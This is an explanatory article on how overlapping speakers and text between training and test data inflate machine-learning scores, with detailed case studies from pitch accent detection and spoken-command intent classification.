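# Repeated words and speakers in training and test data, and why models that score well on one corpus fail on another

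## How test data can repeat the words and speakers of training data

Train-test overlap occurs when the same sentences, names or speakers appear in both the data used to train a machine learning model and the data used to test it. People use the test score to predict how well the model will do on new material, and overlap can make that prediction too high, sometimes by a few points and sometimes by tens of points. The error often goes unnoticed until someone tries the model on a new collection of recordings or texts.

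A *corpus* is a collection of recordings or texts that a team has gathered and labelled under one procedure. The labels are the answers the model has to produce, such as the emotion in a clip or the words of a recording. Researchers divide the corpus into a *training set*, on which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels, and a *test set*, which they keep back to detect *overfitting*. The scikit-learn guide *Cross-validation* describes an overfitted model that only repeats the labels of examples it has seen, and so would score perfectly on those examples but predict nothing useful about new ones. When a corpus is small, researchers often use *cross-validation*: they split it into, say, ten parts, called *folds*, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until they have tested on every fold, and average the scores.

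In *within-corpus evaluation*, researchers train and test a model on different parts of one corpus. In *cross-corpus evaluation*, they train it on one or more corpora and test it on another. If they have several corpora, they can test on each one in turn and train on the rest, which is called *leave-one-corpus-out*. Some of the measures used to score models depend on the *base rate*, the share of a corpus that has a given label.

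| Measure | Definition | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test items that receive the right label | Depends on the base rate |
| Unweighted average recall (UAR) | Share of each class that the model recognises, averaged over classes | 1 divided by the number of classes |
| F1 | 2PR/(P+R), where precision P is the share of the model's positive answers that are right and recall R is the share of true positives it finds | Depends on the base rate |
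| AUC | Chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one | 0.5 |
| Word error rate (WER) | Word substitutions, deletions and insertions, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript; lower is better | No fixed value; it can exceed 1 |

If nine clips in ten are neutral and the rest are angry, a model that labels every clip neutral has an accuracy of 0.9 and a UAR of 0.5.

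### What a random split does

Most splits into training and test data are random, which keeps the two sets similar but can also put copies of the same sentence in both. If a sentence occurs k times in a corpus and a share f of the items goes to training, a copy in the test set has a probability of about 1 − (1 − f)^(k−1) of having at least one other copy in training. With an 80:20 split, that is 80% for a sentence that occurs twice and 99.8% for one that occurs five times. Random splits also put the same speakers in both sets, which is called *speaker overlap*. RAVDESS, one of the emotion corpora that *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) audited, has 1,440 clips from 24 actors, or 60 clips each. A random 80:20 split puts about 48 clips of each actor in training and 12 in the test set, so the test set almost certainly contains no new voices.

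Repetition can be harder to see in text corpora. AIMed is a corpus for detecting which proteins interact. A sentence that names several proteins becomes several items, one for each pair, with identical wording except for the markers on the pair. AIMed has no fixed test set, so earlier researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) compared random folds, which can split these items between training and test data, with folds that kept each source document whole. The F1 of BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, was 77.9 with random folds and 64.4 with whole documents, and two other models also lost 13 to 14 points. Some of that loss may have another cause, because keeping documents whole also removes from the training data other sentences on the same topic from the test documents.

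Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, examined the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series such as heart traces and sensor readings. In 41 of them, the test set was not independent of the training set: 17 contained exact duplicates, and 24 did not properly separate the people or other sources behind the recordings. For 65 datasets, the records were too incomplete to check source separation, so the true number may be higher. Among conversational corpora, *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues in *DailyDialog*, a corpus of written everyday conversations, are word-for-word copies of training dialogues. The same check found one copy in the test set of MELD and none in those of IEMOCAP and EmoryNLP, but it compared only whole dialogues and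 would miss single repeated lines.

Splitting the data by group can prevent this repetition. A *speaker-disjoint split* puts no speaker in both sets, and a *text-disjoint split* does the same for sentences, prompts and scripts. Doing both discards many recordings when every speaker reads every sentence. For example, ten speakers reading ten sentences produce 100 recordings. Holding out two speakers and two sentences leaves 64 recordings for training and 4 for testing. The other 32 must be discarded because each pairs a training speaker with a test sentence or a test speaker with a training sentence.

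### Shortcuts, overfitting and words that matter

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but not elsewhere, and that the task is not meant to measure. The term owes much to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who illustrated it with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

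They classify the rules a model might learn by the data on which each rule works. An overfitting rule works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut also works on new data from the same source, and fails only on data that differ systematically. The intended rule works on both kinds of new data. A random split therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because the regularity that the shortcut relies on is present in both the training and test sets.

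Repetition complicates this scheme. A model that memorises sentences with their labels is overfitting, and an ordinary test set would expose it. If the test set contains the same sentences, the model scores well and the failure appears only on another corpus, as it does with a shortcut. The same can happen with voices if each speaker has only one label, because a model can recognise the speaker and recall the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, in which a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Combining this with each hospital's base rate of pneumonia gave fairly good predictions, but the detector did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

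Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) first specifies which input features are relevant to the task, then defines any correlation between the label and another feature as spurious. A shortcut exists when the model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Swelam and colleagues apply the same reasoning to splits. A test of recognising known people must contain new recordings of people from the training set, while a test of classifying strangers must exclude those people. Duplicates can also be legitimate. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018), Allamanis gives the example of a tool that deciphers deliberately obscured software. Such software is full of copied libraries, so the tool will encounter duplicates in real use and its test should include them.

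Words are a harder case than picture corners or hospitals because they usually do bear on the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. The director's name in a film review scores low on both, since replacing Spielberg with someone else doesn't change the verdict. The word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. If a text describes a sum growing over time, the sentence "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. Yet adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence does not reliably create a contradiction. A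 good model therefore has to use the word together with its context, while a model that relies on the shortcut answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Models often learn the shortcut because training tends to favor whichever cue is easiest to learn. But since words can be legitimate evidence, a model that does worse on unfamiliar vocabulary was not necessarily using shortcuts on familiar vocabulary.

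### Two meanings of lexical overlap

Researchers use "lexical overlap" for two unrelated things. One is *train-test lexical overlap*, which means words, phrases or whole sentences that occur in both the training and the test data. Elangovan and colleagues found an example in SST2, a corpus of film-review snippets labelled positive or negative. The training set contains "good movie" and the test set contains "it's still not a good movie". If common function words are ignored, the two match completely. A model that gave the test snippet the same label as the training snippet would be wrong, so this kind of overlap does not always help.

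*Within-item word overlap* means words that the two sentences of a single test item share, regardless of what was in the training data. In sentence inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and colleagues give the pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor", where the second sentence follows from the first and uses the same content words. "The doctor paid the actor" also uses those words but does not follow from the first sentence. A model that answers "follows" whenever the words match is right about the first pair and wrong about the other, even if none of these sentences occurred in training. Removing training sentences from the test set does not fix this problem.

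A model can easily pick up both kinds of overlap. A text model typically receives each word as a *word embedding*, a vector of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. A test word that also appears in the training data therefore has the same vector in both, and a near-synonym of a training word has a similar vector.

### The arithmetic of seen and unseen items

Let o be the share of test items that repeat training text, s the accuracy on those items and u the accuracy on the others. The overall accuracy is

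A = o·s + (1 − o)·u.

Suppose s = 0.95 and u = 0.60. On a test set with o = 0.8, the accuracy is 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88. On a test set with o = 0.05, the accuracy is 0.0475 + 0.57, or about 0.62. The score falls by 26 points even though the model is the same. Allamanis derives a similar formula for software corpora, in which the measured score is a weighted average of the score on distinct files and the score on surplus copies. The weights can be uneven. In Concode, a set of Java methods, a random 60:40 split would leave about 78% of the test methods with a near-copy in training.

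The equation is equivalent to A = u + o(s − u), so repetition inflates accuracy by o(s − u). Since s − u cannot exceed 1, the inflation cannot exceed o. For the copied dialogues in *DailyDialog*, o is 0.134, so they can add at most 13.4 points of accuracy, and they would add fewer than 5 with the example's values of s and u. A large fall in accuracy between corpora must therefore come from heavy repetition or some other cause.

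A difference between s and u does not prove that the model memorised the repeated items, because they may be short stock phrases that any model would get right. The two may also hardly differ. When Elangovan and colleagues sorted the SST2 test sentences by similarity to the training set, accuracy was 92.8% in the least similar quarter and 92.9% in the most similar one. The value of u may change when the model is tested on another corpus.

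### Other reasons for a lower score on a new corpus

A model may score worse on a new corpus because the shortcuts it learned no longer work there, but there are at least four other possible explanations: new recording conditions, different label definitions, different base rates and a harder test set. In depression corpora, label definitions and base rates can differ together. *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) combines five such corpora. Some define depression by a cut-off on one of two kinds of questionnaire, and one uses clinical diagnosis. The share of depressed speakers ranges from 11% to 52%. Such differences can change accuracy and F1 directly, and they can also change AUC when the corpora are pooled.

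The clearest evidence for a cause other than repetition comes from speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings. Pandey and Wang (2020), in *On Cross-Corpus Generalization of Deep Learning Based Speech Enhancement*, trained models on WSJ, a corpus of read newspaper text, and tested them on WSJ speakers who were absent from training, so speaker overlap could not inflate the scores. They measured intelligibility with STOI, a score that can be read roughly as per cent correct. With loud background babble, their main model raised the score on WSJ from 58.6 to 77.4. On a male speaker from another corpus, IEEE, it raised the score only from 55.0 to 60.4, and two other models made his speech less intelligible than it was before processing. The unprocessed IEEE speech scored slightly lower than the unprocessed WSJ speech, so it is better to compare gains than final scores.

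Pandey and Wang suspected that the cause was the *channel*, the constant effect that a microphone and room have on every recording. On a logarithmic scale, the spectrum of a recording is the spectrum of the speech plus that of the channel, so they averaged the log-spectrum over each corpus's training recordings, subtracted the average from every recording in that corpus, and retrained the model on the result. The gain rose from 5 points to 18 for the male IEEE speaker and from 7 to 18 for a female IEEE speaker, close to the original gain on WSJ. This is strong evidence for the channel explanation, but each IEEE test corpus holds a single speaker, so its average spectrum also contains something of that person's voice, which the subtraction removes along with the channel. The method is also more useful for identifying the problem than for fixing it, because it relies on clean recordings from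 the new corpus. When Pandey and Wang estimated the channel from the noisy speech itself, the improvement was much smaller.

### A comparison that isolates repetition

To isolate the effect of repetition, an experiment must compare a training set that contains the test speakers or sentences with one that doesn't, while keeping the test set, the amount of training data and the recording conditions the same. The difference between the two scores is the effect of repetition. If the model trained without overlap scores even lower on a new corpus, that further drop has other causes, which can include shortcuts that work throughout the original corpus.

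In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for speakers. They used DAIC-WOZ, a corpus of 189 clinical interviews, one per participant, and set aside 38 participants. Half of those participants' speech segments (714) formed the test set. One training set held 5,117 segments from the remaining 151 participants. The second training set was the same size but included 714 segments from the unused half of the test speakers' speech. A fine-tuned version of Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model first trained on unlabelled audio, classified 97.65% of test segments correctly after training with overlap and 58.74% without it. Labelling every participant healthy would be correct for 70% of the 189. Models that could barely tell the speakers apart gained little or nothing from the overlap (at most 10 percentage points), which fits the idea that the other models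 were recognising speakers.

Each participant gave one interview, so training and test segments from the same speaker also share a session, a microphone and a conversation. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these shared conditions from the effect of the voice. It also uses only one random selection of 38 test speakers.

Replacing a random split with a speaker-disjoint one is a looser test of the effect of repeated speakers, because other things change too. Baah-Mensah and Owusu tried this with seven published emotion-recognition models and found drops of 6.9 to 63.1 points. For four of the models, the random-split condition followed the original papers in making altered copies of the recordings, such as ones with added noise or shifted pitch, before splitting the data. Versions of the same recording therefore appeared in both the training and test data, whereas the speaker-disjoint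 condition used clean test recordings. Those four models lost 29 to 63 points, while the three tested without such copies lost 7 to 31. The copies probably account for some of that difference, though the models also differ in design. The largest drops were on SAVEE, a corpus with only four speakers, where holding one out also leaves very few voices to learn from.

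## Pitch accent detection: learning which words are stressed

In pitch accent detection, it is mostly text that repeats, because speech corpora often contain recordings of many people reading the same story. A pitch accent is the extra prominence a speaker gives a word by raising its pitch, lengthening it, saying it more loudly, or a mix of these. *The role of context in neural pitch accent detection in English* (Nielsen, Steedman and Goldwater, 2020) gives the example "They ran out of toilet paper even before the quarantine". An accent on "before" draws attention to the timing, since a listener might have assumed the paper ran out during the quarantine.

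A detector takes a recording, a transcript and the start and end times of each word, and labels each word as accented or unaccented. It learns from the labels of trained annotators, who listen to the recording, look at a plot of its pitch and mark the accents, usually in a notation called ToBI (Tones and Break Indices). ToBI distinguishes several kinds of accent, but detection studies often merge them into one class.

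### How much the words reveal

English speakers usually accent content words, such as nouns and main verbs, and rarely accent function words, such as "of" and "the". Nielsen and colleagues tested this pattern as a rule on the Boston University Radio News Corpus (BURNC), in which professional announcers read the news. Labeling only the content words as accented was correct for 82.2% of words and required no audio or training, while labeling every word as accented was correct for 54.4%. A neural network given only the text also reached 82.2%. Its accuracy held steady as the vocabulary shrank from 3,000 words to about 100, so it had probably learned little beyond the difference between common and uncommon words.

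Nenkova, Brenier and colleagues (2007), in *To Memorize or to Predict*, built a dictionary from 60 conversations in Switchboard, a corpus of telephone speech. For each word, they stored the share of its occurrences that speakers accented, or 0.5 if that share did not differ significantly from one half. "You" got 0.34 and "education" got 0.87. They then predicted that words with values below 0.38 would be unaccented and all others accented. On BURNC, a corpus of broadcast news, this dictionary was right for 82% of words, compared with 83.67% for a dictionary built from BURNC itself. A word's usual accent is therefore useful evidence, and much of it holds even between corpora as different as casual conversation and broadcast news.

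It cannot settle every case, because speakers have some choice about which words to accent. In *Speaker consistency in the realization of prosodic prominence*, Yoon compared five BURNC announcers who had read the same four stories. Pairs of announcers agreed on whether to accent a word 79.81% of the time, on average. (The abstract gives 89.81%, but the figures for the individual pairs average to the lower number.) Some of the disagreement is labelling noise, since trained annotators labelling the same recording agree on only about 91% of words.

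These figures limit how much a model can gain by memorising text. If a share p of speakers would accent a given word, and they choose independently, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Guessing the more common choice is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is never lower. For p = 0.9, the two values are 0.82 and 0.90. On the BURNC stories, copying one other speaker's reading would do no better than the content-word rule. Knowing how most speakers read the sentence is more useful. With 79.81% agreement, it would give the right label for between 80% and 89% of words. A model could learn the common reading from many recordings of the same text, but it can also estimate that reading without repeated text, from whether speakers usually accent each word.

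### Three corpora and a network with two inputs

In *Effects of Word Embeddings on Neural Network-based Pitch Accent Detection*, Stehwien, Vu and Schweitzer (2018) used parts of three English corpora to test whether a detector that works from sound improves when it is also given the words.

| Corpus | Speech | Speakers | Words | Accented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BURNC | Radio news read by announcers | 5 | 26,742 | 51.5% |
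| Boston Directions Corpus (BDC) | Directions, both read and spontaneous | 4 | 19,225 | 45.0% |
| LeaP | Stories read aloud and retold by non-native speakers | 35 | 14,651 | 43.3% |

The paper lists the majority class of BDC as "55.0% accented", but by its own counts 8,646 of the 19,225 words are accented, so the 55% are the unaccented words.

BURNC and LeaP both repeat text. According to *Boston University Radio Speech Corpus* (Ostendorf, Price and Shattuck-Hufnagel, 1996), the laboratory part of BURNC consists of 24 stories that had already been broadcast. The announcers read them once in an ordinary style and again half an hour later in their radio style. LeaP repeats text even more. Stehwien and colleagues estimate that around half of its files are readings of one story. The rest are retellings. *LeaP Corpus* (Edalatishams, 2017) explains that the speakers read a short story aloud and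 then retold it in their own words, so the retellings probably share many of its words.

The acoustic part of the detector is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the recording and measures how strongly each one responds. For each word, the network receives that word and its neighbour on either side, cut into overlapping frames that start 10 milliseconds apart. Six numbers describe each frame's pitch, energy, loudness and voice quality. A seventh marks the frames that belong to the middle word, which the network could not otherwise distinguish from its neighbours. Two layers of 100 filters each, followed by a step that keeps only the strongest responses, reduce this input to 100 numbers.

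These measures carry some information about vocabulary, even though they do not identify vowels and consonants. Function words are short, for example, and when Nielsen and colleagues gave a similar network only the length of each word, it still reached 81.2% on BURNC.

The second input is the word's embedding, a vector of 300 numbers that Stehwien and colleagues took from GloVe or word2vec, two ready-made sets trained on large amounts of text. To keep the embedding from outweighing the acoustic input, they restricted it in two ways. During training, *dropout* discarded a random 80% of its values at each step. A *bottleneck*, a layer with only ten outputs in the main experiments, then compressed what was left. A final layer combined those ten numbers with the 100 acoustic ones to produce a label.

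For within-corpus evaluation, they used ten-fold cross-validation with random folds and state that the folds separate neither speakers nor text. With nine-tenths of the data in training, if only five people had read a test sentence, at least one of the other four readings would be in the training data about 99.99% of the time. For cross-corpus evaluation, they trained on the whole of one corpus and tested on the same ten test sets of another. They ran everything five times and averaged the results.

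### What the embeddings gained and what they cost

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with GloVe embeddings and the ten-output bottleneck. In the last three rows, the training data combine all three corpora, excluding the test fold.

| Training corpus | Test corpus | Acoustic | Acoustic + embeddings | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BURNC | BURNC | 87.1 | 87.5 | 78.5 |
| BURNC | BDC | 74.2 | 75.5 | 71.6 |
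| BURNC | LeaP | 79.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| BDC | BURNC | 82.3 | 82.6 | 75.0 |
| BDC | BDC | 78.0 | 81.2 | 76.0 |
| BDC | LeaP | 76.3 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| LeaP | BURNC | 82.6 | 77.7 | 67.7 |
| LeaP | BDC | 72.1 | 73.0 | 68.0 |
| LeaP | LeaP | 80.5 | 83.5 | 80.9 |
| All three | BURNC | 86.6 | 87.0 | 75.2 |
| All three | BDC | 77.4 | 80.6 | 72.7 |
| All three | LeaP | 80.8 | 83.4 | 77.6 |

For a model trained on LeaP, adding the embeddings raises the score on LeaP from 80.5 to 83.5 but lowers it on BURNC from 82.6 to 77.7. LeaP is also the only corpus where words alone (80.9) score higher than sound alone, though only slightly. Stehwien and colleagues conclude that the overlap in LeaP's text makes detection much easier there, and that the model has overfitted to it.

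As in speech enhancement, gains are more informative than final scores. The accuracy of the full model, which adds embeddings, falls by 5.8 points between LeaP and BURNC. But BURNC is the easiest test set for every acoustic model, and the LeaP-trained acoustic model does 2.1 points better there than on LeaP, so the full model loses 7.9 points relative to it. Comparing the two models also accounts for many other possible causes of a cross-corpus drop, because a new microphone or a different labelling habit affects both models and much of its effect cancels out. Edalatishams reports that LeaP's annotators, who used a modified form of ToBI, had very low reliability when marking tones. But the acoustic model trained on those labels still reached 82.6% on BURNC, so the labels alone are a weak explanation for the loss.

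The cancellation is imperfect because a cue can help less on one corpus than on another for ordinary reasons. Even a model trained on BURNC gains only 0.4 points there from embeddings, so a LeaP-trained model could hardly have gained 3.0. A change near zero would have been unremarkable, but a loss of 4.9 points needs an explanation.

### Did the model memorise the story?

The words-only scores suggest that memorised text accounts for some of the LeaP result, but not most of it. A words-only model trained on BURNC, a corpus of radio news that does not contain the story, was right for 76.0% of the words in LeaP. That is 19 points better than calling every word unaccented, which would have given 56.7%. The LeaP-trained model was 24 points better. Repetition may explain the five-point difference, but so may the way learners of English place their accents.

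In the other direction, the words-only model trained on LeaP was right for 67.7% of the words in BURNC. The content-word rule, which requires no training, scored about 14 points higher, although Nielsen and colleagues measured it on a slightly different selection of the corpus. The model had learned something narrower from LeaP than the difference between content words and function words.

Levow (2009), in *Investigating Pitch Accent Recognition in Non-native Speech*, gives the length of the read English recordings in LeaP as just over 300 syllables each. A story this short has few distinct content words, which could have caused the loss on BURNC in either of two ways. The model may have learned that particular words carry an accent because most readers of the story accented them, and then wrongly applied this to similar words in the news. This shortcut would also have raised the score on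 LeaP. Alternatively, the model may have been trained on too few words to learn anything about the rest of the language, so its outputs for unfamiliar words were more or less arbitrary. This would lower the score on BURNC without having inflated the score on LeaP. The published results fit both explanations.

The final layer may have made things worse. It learned how much to rely on words and on sound from LeaP, where both predicted accents equally well. On BURNC, words were 15 points less accurate than sound (67.7 against 82.6), so the same reliance on words hurt accuracy. On BDC, the gap was only 4 points (68.0 against 72.1), and the embeddings raised the LeaP-trained model's accuracy slightly, from 72.1 to 73.0. If this explanation is right, the narrow bottleneck gave limited protection because ten numbers are enough to encode whether a word tends to be accented.

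Some results are evidence against a general warning about embeddings. When Stehwien and colleagues added them, four of the six transfers from one corpus to another improved by 0.3 to 1.3 points, one got worse by 0.6, and the transfer from LeaP to BURNC got worse by 4.9. They do not report how much the scores varied between runs, so the small changes may be noise. The 4.9-point loss is much larger, but it comes from only one pair of corpora.

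Two further checks are inconclusive about whether the model memorised phrases from the story. If it did, it might do better when it also received the embeddings of neighbouring words. These changed accuracy on LeaP by less than half a point, and with GloVe they added about a point on BDC. But in such a short text, a single content word may be enough to identify the phrase. In the second check, adding BURNC and BDC to the training data lowered the words-only score on LeaP from 80.9 to 77.6, which could mean that the model had learned patterns from the story that don't hold in the other corpora. However, the words-only scores on BURNC and BDC also fell by 3.3 points, so the drop is not specific to LeaP.

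A text-disjoint split within LeaP would have been a better test, but the study did not include one. The selection that Stehwien and colleagues used could hardly provide it, since the retellings follow the same story as the readings. The full corpus also contains informal interviews. If annotators marked the accents in those, researchers could test a model on some speakers' readings of the story, and train it either on the other speakers' readings or on the same number of words from those other speakers' interviews. The difference in the gain from embeddings would show how much the repeated text contributed, apart from the effect of changing from reading to conversation.

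### Four common words

Part of the gain on LeaP has a legitimate explanation. Stehwien and colleagues also measured accuracy on *stopwords*, their term for the frequent words "a", "and", "of" and "to", which word2vec leaves out of its vocabulary. Speakers accent these words only 3% of the time in BURNC, 13% in BDC and 6% in LeaP.

| | BURNC | BDC | LeaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every stopword unaccented | 97% | 87% | 94% |
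| Acoustic model | 98.2% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| With GloVe | 98.2% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| With word2vec | 97.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% |

On LeaP, the acoustic model sometimes predicted accents on these words where the annotators had marked none. With embeddings, it scored the same as if it had labelled them all unaccented. On BDC, the model with embeddings scored higher than labelling them all unaccented would have, so it must have combined the word with the sound. On BURNC, the acoustic model was already almost always right on these words, and the embeddings could add nothing.

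Word2vec has no vectors for the four words, so Stehwien and colleagues gave them the same placeholder vector as every other missing word. In LeaP, 99.9% of the words that received this vector were stopwords, so it identified a stopword nearly as well as a real embedding would have.

The words "a", "and", "of" and "to" make up about 12% of the words in LeaP. Accuracy on them rose by about 7 points, which added 0.9 points to overall accuracy, nearly a third of the 3.0-point gain. That part of the gain came from learning that people seldom accent these words. This is true in all three corpora, so learning it isn't a shortcut.

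### Repeated speakers

Random folds also put the same speakers in the training and test data. Nielsen and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap on BURNC by holding out each of five announcers in turn. Their network, which used both speech and text, classified 89.1% of words correctly with random folds and an average of 87.3% with a held-out speaker, ranging from 84.4% to 89.7%. They also quote held-out-speaker results for an earlier version of Stehwien and colleagues' acoustic network, which average 83.6%, compared with 87.1% for the 2018 version with random folds.

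Holding out a speaker also removes about a fifth of the training data, so repeated voices may account for less than these differences of 2 and 3.5 points. Even so, 83.6% is close to the 82.6% that the acoustic model reached on BURNC after training on LeaP, so much of the drop that seems to come from changing corpus may come from new speakers. The training and test data in these experiments still share text, because the remaining announcers had read some of the same stories as the held-out speaker.

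In the LeaP corpus, Levow found little sign that acoustic detectors depend on familiar voices. Models trained only on native speakers labelled the syllables of six other groups, five of learners and one of near-native speakers, with 77.2% to 83.2% accuracy. Models trained within each of those groups reached 79.1% to 82.5%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, all the speakers were reading aloud, and the models used no information about the words. An acoustic model that carries over well between readers of one text may still do worse on another text.

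### Self-supervised speech models

Researchers have long tested across corpora. *AutoBI* (Rosenberg, 2010) presented a public tool for ToBI labelling, trained on BDC and evaluated on the Columbia Games Corpus, which has different speakers, subject matter and recording conditions. Most studies, however, have trained and tested only on BURNC, and they have split it in different ways. *Automatic recognition of suprasegmentals in speech* (2021) contrasts two studies that cross-validated on the whole corpus with one that used only three female announcers, and warns that their scores are hard to compare.

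More recent detectors use self-supervised speech models, which learn from unlabelled audio, often by predicting hidden parts of it. *Wav2ToBI* (Zhai and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2023) applies Wav2Vec 2.0 to the task, and *Pitch Accent Detection improves Pretrained Automatic Speech Recognition* (Sasu and Schluter, 2025) simplifies that design. *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content* (Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2025) and *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning* (Everson and Ostendorf, 2026) present models that concentrate on *prosody* (the pitch, loudness and timing of speech) and compare them with HuBERT, a general speech model. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares text and speech models on LibriTTS, a large corpus of audiobooks. The labels in that study are degrees of emphasis that a program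 computed from each recording, rather than pitch accents marked by hand.

| Study | Corpus | Separates speakers | Separates texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasu and Schluter | BURNC | Not stated | Yes |
| Wallbridge and colleagues | BURNC | Not stated | Not stated |
| Everson and Ostendorf | BURNC | No | Not stated |
| Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | LibriTTS | Yes | No, but few texts repeat |

Sasu and Schluter kept every news story in the test set out of training because several announcers may have read the same story. They cut the audio into 20-second clips that start every 10 seconds, so each clip shares half its sound with the next, and randomly splitting the clips would also have put some of the same audio in both the training and test sets. Their detector reached an F1 of 0.88, counting an accent as found if the detector placed it within 100 milliseconds of the correct position. A detector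 can evidently score well on BURNC without repeated stories, though the test set may still have included speakers from the training set.

The other two BURNC studies offer indirect evidence that their models gained little from repeated words or voices. Wallbridge and colleagues note that BURNC has no established split, and they used five-fold cross-validation on its laboratory part, where announcers read the same scripts. Their model received only pitch, energy and whether someone was speaking. With a small trained network on top, it detected accented words with an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for HuBERT, which receives the full audio signal and can pick up the words. If recognising repeated sentences were a large advantage on these folds, HuBERT should have scored higher. It did with a simpler linear classifier, but only by 0.59 to 0.57.

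Everson and Ostendorf put about 80% of each announcer's files in the training set and 10% in the test set, so the same announcers appear in both. They then trained versions of their model that removed information about the speaker. In a separate test of identifying the speaker, accuracy fell from 41% to 14%, while the F1 for detecting accented syllables on BURNC fell only from 0.86 to 0.85. This suggests that the detector did not rely heavily on knowing the announcer.

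Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined repeated text directly. Their test set has 4,822 utterances from speakers absent from training. The text of 189 of these utterances also occurs in the training or development data, read by someone else. Every text model was less accurate on those 189 than on the rest, by 1.6 to 5.5 points when choosing among three degrees of emphasis. They conclude that having seen the text does not help. But the repeated utterances may simply be harder, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Also, 143 of them match text in the development set, on which no model was trained, so the training data may have contained few of the 189 texts.

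The repeated texts also allow a more convincing test. When two people read the same sentence, they emphasise different words, so a model that had merely learned the sentence would match both readings about equally well. On the 143 utterances, the two readers agreed on 64.2% of words. A classifier built on Whisper, a speech recognition model, matched the reader in the recording it was given on 80.3% of words and the other reader on only 65.8%. The best text model matched them on 67.4% and 70.6%. The speech model was therefore using the voice and had not merely learned the sentence. This test does not need a text-disjoint split. It needs only a corpus in which several people read the same sentences and the correct labels differ between them, as in LeaP and BURNC.

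## Spoken commands: holding out speakers and holding out phrases

An accent detector can gain only so much from memorising text, because two people who read the same sentence may accent different words. A spoken-command classifier can gain more. The correct label for "turn on the lights" is the same whoever says it, so a model that has learned the sentence has also learned its label.

In *intent classification*, a model must determine from a recording what the speaker wants a device to do. A common test is Fluent Speech Commands, which Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*. It contains 30,043 recordings of 97 people giving commands to a smart home or virtual assistant. Each recording is labelled with an action, an object and a location, such as "activate", "lights" and "none". These three labels together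 make up the intent, and the dataset has 31 distinct intents. An answer counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

Employees of the company Fluent.ai suggested different ways to express each intent, and crowdworkers recorded the resulting 248 phrases. The corpus has about 121 recordings of each phrase on average. The official split puts 77 speakers in the training set, 10 in a validation set (for choosing between versions of a model) and 10 in the test set. No speaker is in more than one set, but all 248 phrases are in all three. A model could therefore get a perfect test score by recognising which of the 248 phrases was spoken and recalling its intent, even if it could not identify the intent of any new phrase.

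In a small experiment, Lugosch and colleagues tested whether their model could understand a phrase missing from its training data. The model has three parts, which detect speech sounds, words and intents. They *pretrained* the first two on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobook recordings, then trained the model on only three commands, "turn on the lights", "turn off the lights" and "switch on the lights". The test set also included "switch off the lights", which outnumbered the familiar phrases. In the training data, "switch" occurred only in commands to turn something on, so a model could have treated the word as meaning "on". The pretrained models did not, and reached 97% accuracy. But a model trained on "bedroom" and "washroom" classified "bathroom" as the bedroom, because "bathroom" sounds more like "bedroom" than like "washroom".

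### Building the two test sets

In *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*, Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021) divided the same recordings in new ways to test voices and wording separately. Each split has one training set and two test sets, one with new speakers saying familiar phrases and one with familiar speakers saying new phrases. In the earlier example of ten speakers and ten sentences, a split that separated both at once had to discard 32 of the 100 recordings. This design puts 16 of those in each test set and discards only the four in which a held-out speaker says a held-out sentence.

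Arora and colleagues choose the speaker test set first, then the phrase test set, and randomly divide the remaining recordings between training and validation. They choose both test sets using *coordinate ascent*, a search method that improves a solution by changing one part at a time. Here, each change moves a block of recordings into or out of the test set. They score the possible test sets with a different formula for each of the two splits.

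For the first split, called Unseen, the formula rewards similarity between the training and test data. The measure is the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a category makes up a share p of the training data and q of the test data, one common form of it is

D = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q),

summed over all categories. It is zero when the shares are identical. If 30% of training speakers but only 10% of test speakers were non-native, it would be 0.27. For the speaker test set, Arora and colleagues minimise the divergence in age, gender, native language and fluency. For the phrase test set, they minimise it for intents and for the length of the phrases. Matching the intents prevents a change in base rates from lowering the score, and leaves other phrases for the same intents in the training data.

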